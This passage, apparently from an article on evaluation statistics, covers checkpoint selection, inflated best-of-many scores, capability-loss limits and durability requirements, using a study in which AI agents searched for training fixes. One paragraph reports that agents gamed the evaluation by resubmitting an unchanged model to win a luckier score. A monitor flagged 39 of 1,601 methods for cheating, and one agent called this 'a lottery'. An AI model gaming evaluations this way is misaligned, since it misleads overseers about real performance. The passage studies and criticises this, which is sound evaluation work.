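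According to Anthropic's summary of the work, Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities". The full report describes the check more cautiously, as ruling out a collapse. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, because several failures share an original model, but a real loss is by far the most likely explanation. GSM8K scores also fell, by 10 points for reward hacking and 5 for social bias. At least seven of the ten methods would therefore breach a 1.5-point limit.

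The non-inferiority test described earlier would be stricter, but it would need many more questions, which is a drawback when agents submit more than 1,600 methods. One compromise is to use a quick check during the search and a larger test on the few best candidates.

### The best of many checkpoints

When many checkpoints are compared, the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If 20 checkpoints would all hedge on 85% of prompts in the long run, and each is measured on 200 prompts, each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 90% on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces this upward bias, because an unusually easy set raises all the scores together, but some of it remains.

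Limits on loss have the same problem. If a checkpoint's worst category has really fallen by 2.5 points and the standard error is one point, the checkpoint has about a one-in-six chance of appearing to meet a 1.5-point limit. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the chance that at least one appears to meet the limit is about 82%. More heavily trained checkpoints tend to have both higher adoption and larger losses, so picking the highest adoption within the limit will favour checkpoints that passed by luck.

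The measured frontier therefore tends to look better than the true one, and adding checkpoints widens the gap, so a method with 50 checkpoints has an unfair advantage over one with five. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their comparison with human researchers, since the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans each submitted an idea without a chance to refine it.

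Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A developer who reruns an evaluation only after a disappointing result exploits noise in much the same way.

As with choosing between training datasets, the remedy is to keep a final set of prompts and regression tests unused until the developer has chosen a checkpoint. The developer then runs that checkpoint and π0 once on this set and reports those scores, even if they are lower. If the checkpoint fails, the developer needs new questions to test the next one properly.

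For safety, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark hidden from the agents to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri, which had played no part in the choice. The chosen method did better than the original model on almost every failure and conversation length. For capability, however, the scores they report for every method come from the same questions that decided which methods passed, so these scores may understate the losses.

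In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers rejected any dataset that significantly worsened one of the ten failures or made the model refuse more harmless requests. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The true difference may be larger, because that attempt was chosen by its score on the same audit.

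### Durability as a separate requirement

So far the choice of checkpoint has used only adoption and loss. If durability is added by averaging it with adoption, high adoption in short conversations can hide low adoption in long ones. Suppose the developer requires hedging on at least 70% of thin-evidence prompts at turn 30, where B hedges on 71% and C on 66%. Averaging these figures with the adoption rates in the table gives 76% for B and 77% for C, so the average favours C even though only B meets the requirement.

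Higher durability also isn't always better, because the model should obey a legitimate request to stop hedging. Averaging adoption across all kinds of instruction would reward a model for ignoring those instructions. The developer should set a separate minimum for each situation that matters. The developer should then choose the checkpoint with the highest adoption among those that meet every minimum and stay within the limits on loss. In this example, that checkpoint is B.

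Tests with long conversations and adaptive attacks take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to run them only on checkpoints that already meet the limits on capability loss. The further-training test is the easiest to leave out, because it requires training each candidate again. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not check whether their fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If no checkpoint meets every requirement, it is better to change the training, perhaps by adding long conversations to the data, than to relax a requirement after seeing the results.
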